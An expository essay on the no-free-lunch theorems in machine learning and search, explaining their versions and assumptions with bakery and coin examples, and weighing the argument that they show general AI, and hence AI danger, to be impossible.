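# The no-free-lunch theorems and the danger of general AI

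## The argument and the terms it uses

The no-free-lunch theorems are a family of mathematical results about learning from experience. David Wolpert published the first of them in the 1990s, for machine learning, the branch of computer science that builds programs that improve with data. He later summed up the theorems in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) as showing that if every possible problem is equally likely, all methods perform equally well. The name comes from the proverb that nobody gets a free lunch, because a method that beats chance on some problems must do worse than chance on others.

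People have since cited the theorems in a different debate, over whether advanced AI could endanger people. Much of the worry concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI that is competent at about as broad a range of problems as people are. Some writers take the theorems to prove that AGI cannot exist, and conclude that the worry is misplaced. This argument is common enough that the forum post *No free lunch theorem is irrelevant* is a complaint about it. The usual answer is that an AI need not master every possible problem to do harm, since mastering the problems that people master may be enough.

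### Learners, problems and priors

**Induction** is the step from observed cases to unobserved ones. The Scottish philosopher David Hume used bread as an example. A customer who has eaten ten loaves from one bakery, and been nourished by each, expects the eleventh to nourish her too. A **learner** is any rule, in a brain or a machine, that turns observed cases into predictions about unobserved ones. The customer's habit of expecting more of the same is a learner, and so is a computer program that takes the record of ten loaves and guesses whether the next will be nourishing.

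In the no-free-lunch theorems, a **problem** is one possible way the world could assign outcomes to cases. Suppose a customer has eaten ten loaves from a bakery, and all ten nourished her. A problem is then a complete list of every loaf the bakery will ever sell, each marked "nourishes" or "does not nourish". On one list every loaf nourishes. On another the first ten nourish and none of the rest do. On others, good and bad loaves follow the tenth in no particular order. All of these lists fit the ten loaves she has eaten. If the bakery will sell only three more loaves before it closes, eight lists (2 × 2 × 2) fit what she has seen, and the eleventh loaf nourishes on exactly four of them.

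The loaves already eaten therefore cannot settle the prediction, and the customer has to rely on an **inductive bias**, which is whatever makes a learner prefer one prediction over another when the data allow both. Hers is the assumption that loaves that look alike will behave alike.

A bias can take the exact form of a **prior**, the probabilities that a learner gives to the possible problems before it has seen any data. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, uses a coin to show how much depends on the prior in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation concerned with those risks. In the case of the loaves, suppose the customer starts by giving every complete list of good and bad loaves the same probability. After ten good loaves, or even a thousand, she must still put the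 chance that the next is good at one half, because on her prior any run of good loaves followed by a bad one is exactly as likely as the same run followed by another good one.

She could instead assume that each loaf has the same fixed but unknown chance of nourishing her, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. After *M* good loaves and *N* bad ones, the probability that the next is good is then (*M* + 1)/(*M* + *N* + 2), which is Laplace's rule of succession. If all ten loaves so far were good, this probability is 11/12. Only her prior has changed, since she has eaten the same loaves in both cases.

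A **uniform average** gives every possible problem, orderly or chaotic, the same weight. Under the theorems, all learners are equal in the sense that they have the same score on this average.

### Hume's problem of induction

Hume asked in 1739 what justifies expecting the next loaf of bread to nourish us. Leah Henderson's encyclopedia entry *The Problem of Induction* reconstructs his answer as a dilemma. The inference from past loaves to the next one relies on a principle of uniformity, that unobserved cases resemble observed ones. Logic alone cannot establish this principle, because the course of nature could change tomorrow without contradiction. Experience cannot establish it either, because anyone who argues that the future will resemble the past on the grounds that it always has is already assuming the principle. Hume attributed such inferences to custom, a natural instinct that reasoning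 neither produces nor prevents, and he did not expect people to stop making them.

Some philosophers have tried to argue that logic can show the next loaf will *probably* nourish, even if it cannot show that it will. But as the two priors above illustrate, what counts as probable depends on the prior, and with equal weight on every list the probability stays at one half for ever. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, draw a parallel between Hume's problem and the theorems. The theorems, they write, promote the sceptical conclusion that all learning algorithms equally lack justification. If one thinks of an algorithm as driven by data alone, then it must have some bias built into it, and that bias needs to be justified.

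Hume asked what justifies a prediction, whereas the argument about AI concerns what a learner can achieve. A learner may correctly predict for a lifetime that bread will nourish, even though nobody can justify the prediction without circular reasoning.

### The argument in five steps

Set out in full, the case against the danger runs as follows.

1. Averaged over all possible problems, no learner does better than any other.
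2. A general intelligence would have to do better than other learners over all possible problems.
3. So there is no general intelligence.
4. The danger of AI depends on general intelligence.
5. So the danger is unfounded.

Steps 1, 2 and 4 are premises, and the other two are supposed to follow from them. Step 1 is the mathematics. Step 2 is a claim about what "general intelligence" means, and step 4 is an empirical claim about what an AI would have to be capable of before it could do great harm.

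The conclusion follows only if "general intelligence" means the same thing in steps 2 and 4. If it means beating other learners over every conceivable list of loaves, including the patternless ones, then step 4 is the claim that an AI is harmless unless it can do that. If it means competence about as broad as a human being's, then step 2 becomes the claim that nobody could have such competence without beating other learners over every list.

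Versions of the first three steps are easy to find. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) starts from the equal scores on a uniform average, infers that all learning ability needs an inductive bias, and concludes that "general learning" means nothing until someone specifies the range of tasks. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) use the theorem against any definition of AGI that covers everything computable. They argue that no system could meet such a definition and that it is therefore useless as a research goal.

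Steps 4 and 5 are harder to find stated by someone who believes them. AISafety.info, a website of introductory articles on AI risk, gives the whole argument, from the theorems to the conclusion that worries about AGI are overblown, but attributes it only to "some". The five steps are best read as a reconstruction of an argument that individual authors follow part of the way.

### Chollet's essay on the intelligence explosion

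François Chollet, who created the neural-network software library Keras, developed the argument further than most. In his 2017 essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion", he argued that an intelligence explosion cannot happen. This is a hypothetical process in which an AI slightly better than people at solving problems designs a better AI, which designs a better one again, until machines are far more intelligent than humans.

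Chollet cited the theorem early in the essay, in a passage that both MIRI's reply and Mind Matters' *Software pioneer says general superhuman artificial intelligence is very unlikely* quote. He wrote that there is no such thing as "general" intelligence and that we know this "for a fact" from the theorem, which he summarized as "no problem-solving algorithm can outperform random chance across all possible problems". He concluded that if intelligence is a problem-solving algorithm, "it can only be understood with respect to a specific problem".

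Chollet takes only this from the theorem directly, and then turns to observation. Each AI system of 2017 did one narrow thing, such as playing Go or sorting images into categories. Octopuses and humans are each good at living as their own species does. He doubts that a human brain placed in an octopus's body would survive for more than a few days, and he cites children who grew up outside human society and never acquired language. He then draws the inference central to his thesis, that if intelligence depends on a particular body, environment, upbringing and problem to solve, nobody can raise it without limit by improving the brain alone. The theorem bears only on the last of these conditions, and for the other three Chollet relies on his observations about animals and people.

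Much of his essay does not depend on the theorem. He points out, in what he calls a "purely empirical statement", that none of the billions of human brains has designed an intelligence greater than itself. He also holds that our surroundings, not our brains, now limit what we achieve, that most human intelligence resides in civilisation and its tools, and that bottlenecks keep the progress of self-improving systems roughly linear.

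Chollet argues against an intelligence explosion, not against danger from AI in general. Of the five steps, he asserts the first three. He comes closest to the last two when he remarks that people with exceptionally high IQs would take over the world if intelligence were all that mattered, "just as some people fear smarter-than-human AI will do". He bases that argument on what clever people have failed to do, not on the theorem.

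Chollet returned to the theorem in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) and added a qualification that his earlier essay lacked. He explained that "every possible problem" refers to a uniform distribution over problems, which does not describe the tasks that matter in our universe. He also asked whether human intelligence would extend to every possible task in the universe, and took the view that it is general only "in a limited sense", a phrase Goldfeder and colleagues quote from the paper.

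### The reply

The standard reply can take the same form.

- **A.** To be dangerous, an AI needs competence only on the problems that matter in the actual world.
- **B.** People have that competence.
- **C.** So a machine that matched people on those problems could be dangerous.

AISafety.info states the central idea of the reply as "AGI is only required to perform well in one universe - ours." The reply disputes step 4, if "general intelligence" there has the demanding sense used in step 2, because under statement A danger depends on something much less demanding. It does not dispute step 1.

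The reply's step from B to C rests on the unstated assumption that a machine could match people at all. Arbital's *No-Free-Lunch theorems are often irrelevant* argues for part of this assumption. Human intelligence works in the real world, so no such theorem can rule out an intelligence that works at least that well, and a brain is a physical system to which the same mathematics applies. This removes one obstacle in principle, but it does not show that engineers can build the machine.

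The words "could be dangerous" also need care, because statement A is about competence, and a competent machine might have no tendency to do harm. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and a co-author of the paper by Goldfeder and colleagues, makes a similar distinction. He told a podcast that there is no such thing as general intelligence, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. Yet he answered those who fear superintelligent machines by saying that being intelligent and wanting to dominate are "two different things". Someone could accept A and B, and accept that the machine is possible, and still object to C on those grounds.

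### Which step each objection denies

None of the critics disputes step 1. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson called the theorem trivial because it means only that nobody can beat brute-force search on random instances of a problem. He objected to Chollet's using it to draw conclusions about the limits of AI. His objection is therefore to step 2, where the argument moves from random problems to intelligence.

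In MIRI's reply, Yudkowsky attacks the same step. He grants that people would do badly in a universe where the future had no compactly describable relation to the past. But people do not live in such a universe, and he thinks it reasonable to call a learner more general when it does well across more of the environments that the real world is liable to produce. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also denies step 2. He wrote in answer to the podcast that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, the ability to do well in all computable environments. The Decoder reports that Hassabis concedes that any finite system must specialise to some degree around what it is learning, but still calls human brains "extremely general". Arbital's point about the brain also counts against step 2, because if steps 1 and 2 together ruled out general intelligence in machines,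 they would also rule out whatever general intelligence people have. Since step 1 is a theorem, the fault would have to lie in step 2.

Other critics can grant step 2 and deny step 4. Goldfeder and colleagues agree that nothing is truly general, including human beings, but hold that AI can be "groundbreaking and powerful" without generality. They are discussing usefulness, not danger, but the systems they hope for would learn to outdo people at anything important that people can do. Steven Byrnes, in *The No Free Lunch theorem for dummies*, imagines a worldwide community of researchers who think a thousand times faster than we do and can copy themselves at will. He observes that this is compatible with the theorem, and that nobody would hesitate to call such an AI superintelligent.

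The computer scientist Boaz Barak (2017), in *On the impossibility of intelligence explosion*, denies step 4 for a different reason. He thinks the danger does not depend on general intelligence, under any definition. He agrees with parts of Chollet's essay and sees little use in framing the risk in terms of "intelligence". But he sides "with the alarmists" in worrying about technology whose makers cannot fully predict its behaviour and whose failures could be very bad.

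Even a decisive objection to step 2 or step 4 would leave the conclusion at step 5 open, because it can be reached in other ways. In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, for example, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) also declare AGI impossible and the fears exaggerated, but they argue from the claim that mathematics cannot adequately model complex systems such as human beings. In his reply to Chollet, Yudkowsky accordingly set out only to test the essay's arguments, and did not claim to have made the whole case that an intelligence explosion is possible.

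## What the no-free-lunch theorems prove

All the critics of the five-step argument accept its first step, the mathematics. But "no free lunch" is the name of several theorems that prove different things. Some compare learners by their average score over all problems, so they depend on how much weight each problem gets. Others show that every learner fails on some problem that a different learner solves, which is true no matter how likely each problem is.

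### Equal scores on average

In *A Conservation Law for Generalization Performance*, Schaffer (1994) proved that good performance in some learning situations must come with equally bad performance in others. In *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, Wolpert (1996) showed that for any two learning algorithms, there are "as many" problems on which the first makes fewer errors as problems on which the second does.

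Both results concern classification, the task of sorting cases into categories. In the simplest setting, there are finitely many possible inputs, each labelled yes or no. A problem is a labelling, a complete list of the inputs with their labels. The learner gets some of the labelled inputs as training data and predicts the labels of the rest.

If every labelling has the same weight and only errors on inputs outside the training data count, every learner has an average error of exactly one half, the same as guessing by coin toss.

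1. Fix the training data. The labellings that fit the data all agree on the seen inputs, and between them they cover every possible combination of labels for the unseen ones.
2. Pick one unseen input. The remaining labellings fall into pairs that are identical except at that input, where one has a yes and the other a no.
3. The training data are the same for both labellings in a pair, so the learner makes the same guess for both. It is right for one and wrong for the other.
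4. Averaged over the remaining labellings, its error on that input is therefore one half. The same goes for every other unseen input, and so for all of them together.
5. None of this depended on which data the learner saw, so the average stays at one half when it runs over all possible training data as well.

The proof does not depend on how the learner arrives at its guess, so it applies to every learner, including absurd ones.

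### An example with sixteen kinds of loaf

Suppose each loaf in a bakery is dark or pale, round or long, seeded or plain, and fresh or a day old, which makes 16 kinds (2⁴). If each kind either nourishes or does not, there are 65,536 ways (2¹⁶) to label the kinds as nourishing or not. A customer tries ten kinds, and all ten nourish her. Six kinds remain untried, so 64 labellings (2⁶) still fit what she knows.

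One rule she could follow is to continue the pattern and predict that all six untried kinds will nourish. Another is to reverse it and predict that none will. The table sorts the 64 labellings by how many of the untried kinds in fact nourish.

| Untried kinds that nourish | Number of labellings | Correct predictions, continuing the pattern | Correct predictions, reversing the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
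| 6 | 1 | 6 | 0 |
| 5 | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| 4 | 15 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 20 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 15 | 2 | 4 |
| 1 | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 6 |

Over all 64 labellings, each rule makes 192 correct predictions, an average of three out of six. Continuing the pattern does better on 22 labellings, reversing it does better on another 22, and the two tie on the remaining 20.

A subtler rule would not help. Suppose that among the ten kinds she tried, every seeded loaf had nourished her and no plain one had, and that she predicted the same pattern for the other six. Her predictions would still match one of the 64 labellings in all six places, six labellings in five places, fifteen in four places, and so on, with the same counts as before. The results for the first ten loaves don't matter either. They could turn out in 1,024 (2¹⁰) ways, but each leaves 64 labellings for the other six, and her predictions average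 three correct out of six across them.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald give an even smaller example, in which the cases arrive one at a time. Someone predicts on each of three mornings whether the porridge will be tasty, knowing only how it was on the previous mornings. There are eight possible histories and 128 possible rules for predicting. Each rule gets all three mornings right in exactly one history, two right in three histories, one right in three histories, and none right in one. This is because, for any given rule, each sequence of hits and misses comes from exactly one history. For instance, if the rule predicts "tasty" on the first morning and is wrong, the porridge was not tasty, and that determines what the rule predicts next.

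### The conditions on the average-case theorem

The result changes if errors on the training data count too. A customer who remembers the ten kinds she has tried gets those ten right, plus three of the other six on average, so she averages 13 out of 16, compared with 8 for a customer who ignores her experience. Wolpert considered error on unseen cases the more natural measure of how well a learner generalises, but Sterkenburg and Grünwald note that error over all inputs is the measure used in most of learning theory.

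This difference partly explains why the theorem can coexist with the many published guarantees that particular learning methods work. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, Wolpert also points out that such guarantees typically hold the problem fixed and average over the data the learner might have received, whereas his theorems hold the data fixed and average over the problems that might have produced them. Suppose a learner makes few errors on a large training set, and chose its answer from a limited stock of candidate rules, so that it could not have fitted just any data. Wolpert showed that, without further assumptions, one still cannot conclude that its error on unseen cases is probably small.

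The theorem also depends on how mistakes are scored. The loaf example uses zero-one loss, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. In a 1995 working paper, Wolpert showed that some learners do better than others under other scoring rules, such as squared error. For example, let 1 mean "nourishes" and 0 mean "does not", and let the customer answer with any number from 0 to 1. If she always answers 1, her squared error is 0 half the time and 1 half the time, an average of 1/2. If she always answers 1/2, her squared error is always 1/4. Always answering 1/2 therefore gives a lower error on the uniform average, even though it involves learning nothing about bread.

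The theorem also requires the learner to be a definite rule for turning data into predictions. Wolpert imagines two scientists with the same set of favourite learning algorithms. One chooses among them by cross-validation, which means training each algorithm on part of the data, testing it on the rest and keeping the one that does best. The other runs the same tests but keeps the one that does worst. Since each scientist follows a fixed procedure, each counts as a learner, and their scores are equal under the theorem. Wolpert concedes that it is difficult to produce actual problems on which the second scientist wins, but there must be as many of them as there are problems on which the first wins, once each is weighted by the size of the win.

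The theorems' most important condition is that every labelling gets equal weight. Sterkenburg and Grünwald report that some unequal weightings also give equal scores, but only if they keep a certain symmetry. *For Every Generalization Action, Is There Really an Equal and Opposite Reaction?*, a reply to Schaffer, accepts that his law is true but argues that his way of adding up performance is relevant only in a uniformly random universe.

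### The version for search

Optimisation is the search for whatever gives the best value of some quantity, such as the recipe that makes the best bread. *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (Wolpert and Macready, 1997) proves a similar theorem for this kind of search. It assumes a finite number of points to try and a finite number of possible values. A problem is a function that gives each point a value, and the algorithm can learn about the function only by trying points. After each trial, it uses the results so far to choose the next point.

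Averaged over all such functions, every algorithm has the same chance of finding any given series of values in a given number of trials. As with classification, among the functions that agree with the trials so far, every possible value occurs equally often at every untried point, so no choice of where to look next is better than any other. Suppose a baker has 16 recipes, each of which makes either good bread or bad, which again gives 65,536 possible functions. Whatever system he uses to pick the next untried recipe, his first three attempts will all be bad on exactly one eighth of these functions.

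Wolpert and Macready illustrate the result with hill climbing, a method that moves from the current point to the best neighbouring point. Averaged over all functions, it finds high values no faster than hill descending, which moves to the worst neighbouring point, and neither method beats trying points at random. Aaronson's remark about brute-force search describes this result.

A learning algorithm estimates a whole function from a fixed set of data, while a search algorithm gathers its own data one point at a time. The search algorithm doesn't need to predict anything, because only the values it finds count. The search theorem therefore holds for any measure of performance based on those values, whereas the learning theorem needs a suitable loss, such as zero-one loss.

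In the search theorem, Wolpert and Macready count only distinct trials, so revisiting a point does not count against an algorithm, and they ignore computing time. They also exclude methods that exploit the known structure of partial solutions, because such methods use more information than the values of the points they have tried. Two algorithms with equal averages can still differ in other ways. For example, one may do much better than the other on a few functions and slightly worse on many.

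Wolpert and Macready also explain why search algorithms can still work well in practice. An algorithm's expected score is its average score across all functions, weighted by each function's probability. If all functions are equally probable, every algorithm has the same expected score. Otherwise, the expected score depends on how well the algorithm does on the functions it is likely to meet.

In *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction* (2021), Wolpert writes that the theorems apply to optimisation but only to "certain aspects" of supervised learning (learning from labelled examples).

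### A problem on which the learner fails

A weaker claim does not involve an average. Sterkenburg and Grünwald state that for any learner that works from data alone, there is a situation in which it performs badly while another such learner performs well. This follows from the average-case theorem. If a learner's average error is one half, then its error is at least one half on at least one labelling. A learner that always answers with that labelling, whatever data it receives, makes no errors there.

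The textbook *Understanding Machine Learning*, by Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Shai Ben-David, proves a version with an explicit bound. *No-free-lunch theorem for machine learning* (Hirata, 2026) gives that proof in a form that a computer can check line by line. Suppose the learner receives *m* training examples, where *m* is less than half the number of possible inputs. Then there is a problem on which some predictor makes no errors, but the learner has an error above 1/8 with probability at least 1/7. "Error" here is the chance of mislabelling a newly drawn example, which may be one the learner has already seen. The result therefore does not depend on Wolpert's way of counting errors.

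The proof reuses the pairs of labellings. Suppose the customer will eat seven loaves, and choose 14 of the 16 kinds.

1. She draws her seven loaves at random from the 14 kinds, possibly getting some kinds more than once. At least seven kinds remain that she has not tried.
2. For any untried kind, the possible labellings fall into pairs that differ only there. She makes the same prediction for both labellings in a pair and is wrong for one of them. Over all 16,384 labellings (2¹⁴), her average error on that kind is one half.
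3. Untried kinds make up at least half of the 14, so her average error over all 14 kinds is at least 1/4.
4. An average of at least 1/4 over the labellings means that her expected error is at least 1/4 on one or more of them. Choose one of those.
5. On that labelling, her error must exceed 1/8 with probability at least 1/7. Otherwise, even if her error were 1 whenever it exceeded 1/8, her expected error would be less than 1/7 × 1 + 6/7 × 1/8, which is 1/4.

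Steps 2 to 4 average uniformly over the labellings only to show that a bad labelling exists. The conclusion holds even if the labellings are not equally likely.

This conclusion is also much weaker than the claim that all learners do equally well on average. Even if every learner fails on some problem, one learner can still be better than another on almost all problems. The bad problem depends on the learner and on the number of examples, and the theorem leaves open how many such problems there are or whether anyone will ever meet one. With more loaves, the customer might do well on the same labelling, and once she has tried every kind she need make no more mistakes. Anyone who bases the argument against general AI on this theorem doesn't have to defend the uniform average, but starts from a weaker premise.

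### A sequence that defeats its predictor

A learner can keep failing forever, even with endless data. Suppose a predictor guesses each bit in an endless sequence of 0s and 1s from the bits before it. The predictor is *computable* if a computer program can carry it out, and a sequence is computable if a program can generate it. The philosopher Hilary Putnam showed how to defeat any computable predictor, and *Absolutely No Free Lunches!* (Belot, 2020) quotes the passage as a model of this kind of result.

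The method, known as diagonalisation, builds an infinite sequence in which each bit is the opposite of what the predictor predicts from the bits before it. If it predicts 0 for the first bit, for example, the first bit is 1. The predictor is therefore wrong about every bit. The sequence is still computable, because a program can generate it by repeatedly running the predictor on the bits so far and adding the opposite of its prediction.

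For example, suppose a predictor guesses whichever bit has been more common so far, and guesses 0 if there is a tie. At the start there is a tie, so it guesses 0, and the first bit is 1. Now 1 is more common, so it guesses 1, and the second bit is 0. That makes another tie, so it guesses 0, and the third bit is 1. The sequence continues 1, 0, 1, 0 forever. It is so regular that a predictor that always guesses the opposite of the last bit gets everything right from the second bit on.

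No computable predictor can therefore succeed on every computable sequence. This limits a natural response to the average-case theorem, which is to keep only the problems that follow a rule. If "follow a rule" means that some program can generate the sequence, every computable predictor still fails on some of the remaining problems. Belot cites a theorem by Bārzdiņš that a single computable predictor can succeed on a whole set of computable sequences only if they all fall within some common limit on computing resources. Blum and Blum described the sequences that such a predictor can predict as essentially those "that can be computed rapidly".

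The limit arises because the predictor must be computable. Belot explains in *Mechanical Turkeys* that a learner with no computational constraints can always succeed on a family of sequences that can be listed one after another. It finds the first sequence on the list that agrees with the data so far and predicts that sequence's next term. The computable sequences form such a family, because each has a program and all programs can be listed. But no program can work out which programs run for ever without getting stuck. Solomonoff induction, an ideal method that gives more weight to sequences with shorter programs, also escapes the construction because it is not computable.

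### How much each predictor misses

The diagonal construction yields one sequence on which a given predictor fails. In *Absolutely No Free Lunches!*, Belot compares the sequences on which a predictor fails with those on which it succeeds. He calls his results "absolute" because they do not require assigning probabilities to the sequences.

Suppose first that a predictor succeeds on a sequence if, from some point on, all its predictions are right. The bits before that point then determine the rest of the sequence, because each later bit is whatever the predictor predicts. So a predictor has no more successes than there are finite strings of bits. Finite strings can all be listed one after another, but no list can contain every infinite sequence. In this sense, every predictor fails on vastly more sequences than it succeeds on.

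Belot also considers a more lenient standard, under which the predictor may keep making mistakes for ever as long as the fraction of its predictions that are wrong shrinks towards zero. A predictor that always guesses 1 then succeeds on every sequence whose 0s, if it has any, appear only at positions 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. These sequences alone are too many to list, so the simple comparison no longer works. Belot instead uses a concept from topology, the *meagre* set.

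Meagre sets can be defined by a game in which two players build an infinite sequence by taking turns to add a finite string of bits of any length. A set of sequences is meagre if the second player has a strategy that keeps the result out of the set, whatever the first player does. The sequences on which a predictor succeeds under the lenient standard form a meagre set, because on each turn the second player can add at least as many bits as there are already, each the opposite of what the predictor guesses. After each of her turns, at least half of all the predictions so far have been wrong, so the share of mistakes does not converge to zero. If the predictor is computable, so is her strategy. Belot uses this to show that successes are rare, in a corresponding sense, even among the computable sequences.

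A set of sequences can be rare in this sense without being improbable. The predictor that always guesses 1 succeeds on only a meagre set of sequences, but it would never make a mistake in a world that produced only 1s. Belot's comparison describes the space of possible sequences, not which of them a learner is likely to encounter.

Belot's other results compare predictors. Every predictor has what he calls an evil twin, which always makes the opposite guess and so succeeds only on sequences where the original fails. For every predictor there is also another that succeeds on all the same sequences and on others. Suppose predictor *T* fails on a computable sequence *s*. A new predictor can follow *T* until it makes a mistake, then predict the bits of *s* until it makes another, then return to *T*, and so on. If the true sequence is *s*, or one that *T* would eventually get right, the new predictor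 eventually stops making mistakes. It is strictly better than *T*, but the diagonal construction also applies to it. Putnam concluded that "there cannot exist a cleverest learning machine".

As Sterkenburg and Grünwald observe, this conflicts with the idea that all learners are equivalent. Some computable predictors are better than others, although none is best. The improvement would not change a uniform average. The new predictor also succeeds on *s* and on any other sequence that *T* misses but that matches *s* from some point on. These sequences can all be listed one after another, so under equal weights their total probability is zero.

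Belot also considers learners that give probabilities instead of definite guesses, for sequences generated by a random process. Nobody can predict the tosses of a fair coin, but such a learner can discover that the coin is fair. Laplace's rule of succession, which the customer used to predict her eleventh loaf, converges to the right probability for a coin with any fixed bias. But the processes that any one learner can learn in this way again form a meagre set, and again no learner is best.

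### The versions compared

The last column of the table shows which versions need the uniform average.

| Version | What it assumes | What it concludes | Does it need the uniform average? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average case, classification | Finitely many inputs; zero-one loss; only errors on unseen inputs count | Every learner has an average error of one half | Yes, or another weighting with enough symmetry |
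| Average case, search | Finitely many points and values; only distinct trials count | Every search algorithm performs equally well on average | Yes, or another weighting with enough symmetry |
| Worst case, classification | The training examples number fewer than half the possible inputs; errors on all inputs count | Every learner has a problem on which its error exceeds 1/8 with probability at least 1/7, though another learner makes no errors on it | No, except as a step in the proof |
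| Diagonal construction | An endless sequence of bits; a computable predictor | Some computable sequence makes every prediction wrong, though another computable predictor masters it | No |
| Belot's comparisons | An endless sequence of bits; success means being right, or nearly always right, in the long run | Every predictor fails on far more sequences than it masters; some predictors are strictly better than others, but none is best | No |

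## Whether every possible problem should count equally

The average-case theorems give every possible problem the same weight. This is valid mathematics, since scores can be averaged with any weights. But the argument against general AI depends on this average for a conclusion about learners in the real world, so the weights have to be reasonable.

### What equal weight commits a person to

Suppose a woman is about to toss a coin 1,000 times and gives every possible sequence of heads and tails the same probability. She is then almost certain that about half the tosses will land heads, even though her choice can look like the modest one of someone who knows nothing about the coin. Most of the sequences contain roughly as many heads as tails, so she must put the chance of getting between 450 and 550 heads at about 99.9 per cent. Someone who uses Laplace's rule of succession starts by treating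 every number of heads from 0 to 1,000 as equally likely, and so gives the same range a chance of about 10 per cent.

She also cannot learn, and neither could the customer who gave every list of loaves the same probability. In Yudkowsky's example, from MIRI's reply to Chollet, the coin comes up heads 1,000 times in a row, and she must still give heads a probability of one half on the next toss, whereas Laplace's rule gives 1,001/1,002. Schurz (2020), in *Meta-Induction*, takes the general formula from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap. The probability that the next event has some property stays at one half, however many of the events so far have had it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald trace the observation to George Boole, who noted in 1854 that if each ball in a bag is equally likely to be black or white, the balls already drawn are no guide to the next.

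Giving all sequences equal weight is a strong assumption, because it means that past observations provide no information about future ones. Aaronson relied on this point when he dismissed the theorem as a limit on AI, since his "random instances" are problems drawn with equal weights. His objection is fair for the average-case theorems. It does not apply to the worst-case results, which hold under any weighting, but those show only that each learner fails on some problem.

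Yudkowsky adds that giving up the uniform prior does little harm, even if the world turns out to be random. One way to measure the harm is to compare the probabilities that the two people gave in advance to the sequence that came up. If it contains exactly 500 heads, the uniform prior gave it about 25 times as much probability as Laplace's rule did. If it contains 1,000 heads, Laplace's rule gave it about 10²⁹⁸ times as much as the uniform prior did. Laplace's rule still can't do better on every sequence, because each person has a total probability of 1 to share out among them. It gets an enormous advantage on a few lopsided sequences in exchange for a small disadvantage on a great many balanced ones.

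### Which weightings keep the scores equal

A defender of the argument could answer that the weights need not be equal, since some unequal weightings also make all learners tie. For search, *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, by Igel and Toussaint, identifies exactly which weightings do this. Two functions belong to the same group if each value occurs as often in one as in the other. All search algorithms perform equally well, on every measure of performance, if and only if functions in the same group are equally probable, though one group may be more probable than another.

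For the baker with 16 recipes, each good or bad, the functions fall into 17 groups, one for each possible number of good recipes. If he is sure that exactly three are good, and every set of three is equally likely to be the good ones, then no order of trying them is better than another, and he will need 4.25 attempts on average to find a good one. (The general formula is the number of points plus one, divided by the number of good points plus one.) If he has reason to think that good recipes tend to resemble one another, some sets of three become more likely than others. The condition then fails, and he can use a success to decide which recipe to try next.

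Suppose the baker considers only some of the functions and treats those as equally likely. The algorithms tie only if this set of functions is *closed under permutation*, which means that shuffling the values of any function in the set among the recipes always gives a function that is also in the set. Few sets meet this condition. With four recipes there are 16 functions and 65,535 non-empty sets of them, of which 31 qualify. With 16 recipes, 131,071 sets qualify, out of a total that has 19,729 digits.

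On its own, this count proves little about the real world. It treats all sets of problems as equally likely, so it is open to the same objection as the uniform average, and the few sets that are closed under permutation might happen to be the ones people face. Igel and Toussaint raise this possibility and answer that real search problems usually have some structure, in which certain points are neighbours and the value does not jump from the lowest to the highest between them. A set of functions that obeys such a limit cannot be closed under permutation, because some shuffle of the values would put the highest next to the lowest. A cap on the number of local minima, the points with lower values than all their neighbours, can also prevent a set from being closed in this way.

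When the condition fails, some algorithm does better than another on some measure. The baker still doesn't know which algorithm to use, or whether the difference is large enough to matter. Igel and Toussaint speak of a "Free Appetizer" rather than a free lunch.

### Wolpert's defence of the average

Wolpert has always accepted that some algorithms do better than others in practice. He asks what anyone can prove without assumptions, and Sterkenburg and Grünwald show that his answer changed. In 1992 he argued that nobody can rule out in advance a universe with completely random labels, so reasoning alone cannot settle how to generalise. By 1996 he was making the stronger claim that, before experience, there are no distinctions between learners, and that the uniform distribution is the average case rather than an exceptional one.

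He supported this with a theorem that averages over priors, which are ways of distributing probability among problems, instead of over the problems themselves. Every learner ties on this average too. If cross-validation does well under some priors, it must do correspondingly badly under the rest. Wolpert concluded that anyone who relies on a learner has to show that the true prior is one that suits it.

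The theorem about priors reintroduces the uniform average. Two tosses of a coin, for example, have four possible outcomes, and a prior divides a probability of 1 among them. If all possible divisions are averaged with equal weight, by symmetry each outcome receives one quarter, which is the uniform prior. Wolpert's proof uses this symmetry. Schurz (2023), in *Meta-induction as a solution to the no free lunch theorem*, therefore calls the averaging over priors a second-order version of the same assumption, and Sterkenburg and Grünwald say that critics can raise the same objection to the average over priors.

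Sterkenburg and Grünwald also think that earlier critics conceded too much. Several had replied that real-world problems are not uniformly distributed. Wolpert agreed but asked them to prove it, and they could not. Sterkenburg and Grünwald think Wolpert should instead have justified his own use of a uniform distribution, beginning with what his probabilities mean. If they are degrees of belief, they depend on the idea that ignorance calls for equal probabilities, which philosophers and statisticians long ago abandoned as an objective rule. If they are physical chances, some process must determine which problems arise, and Wolpert has not fully described it.

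Wolpert reads the theorems more modestly in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* He writes that they are "in no sense" an argument for a uniform distribution over problems, which he treats as a tool for proving results about other distributions. Researchers have spent thousands of working years on the travelling salesman problem, the search for the shortest route through a list of cities, and he presumes that their algorithms now suit the kinds of route that interest them. But he insists that saying only that the real distribution is non-uniform gives no reason to choose one algorithm over another.

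On that reading, the theorem cannot support the argument against general AI, because the argument depends on a claim about which problems real learners face. Wolpert says the theorem contains no such claim.

### Learners that are given a model

Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that a learning algorithm can be defended even if nobody can prove what the true distribution is. The theorems treat a learner as a rule that takes in only data, but many standard algorithms also need the user to supply a *model*, such as a set of candidate rules to choose from. The algorithm and the model together form a learner in Wolpert's sense, which has a bias and fails on some problems. But one can still distinguish mathematically between algorithms that make good use of whatever model they are given and those that don't.

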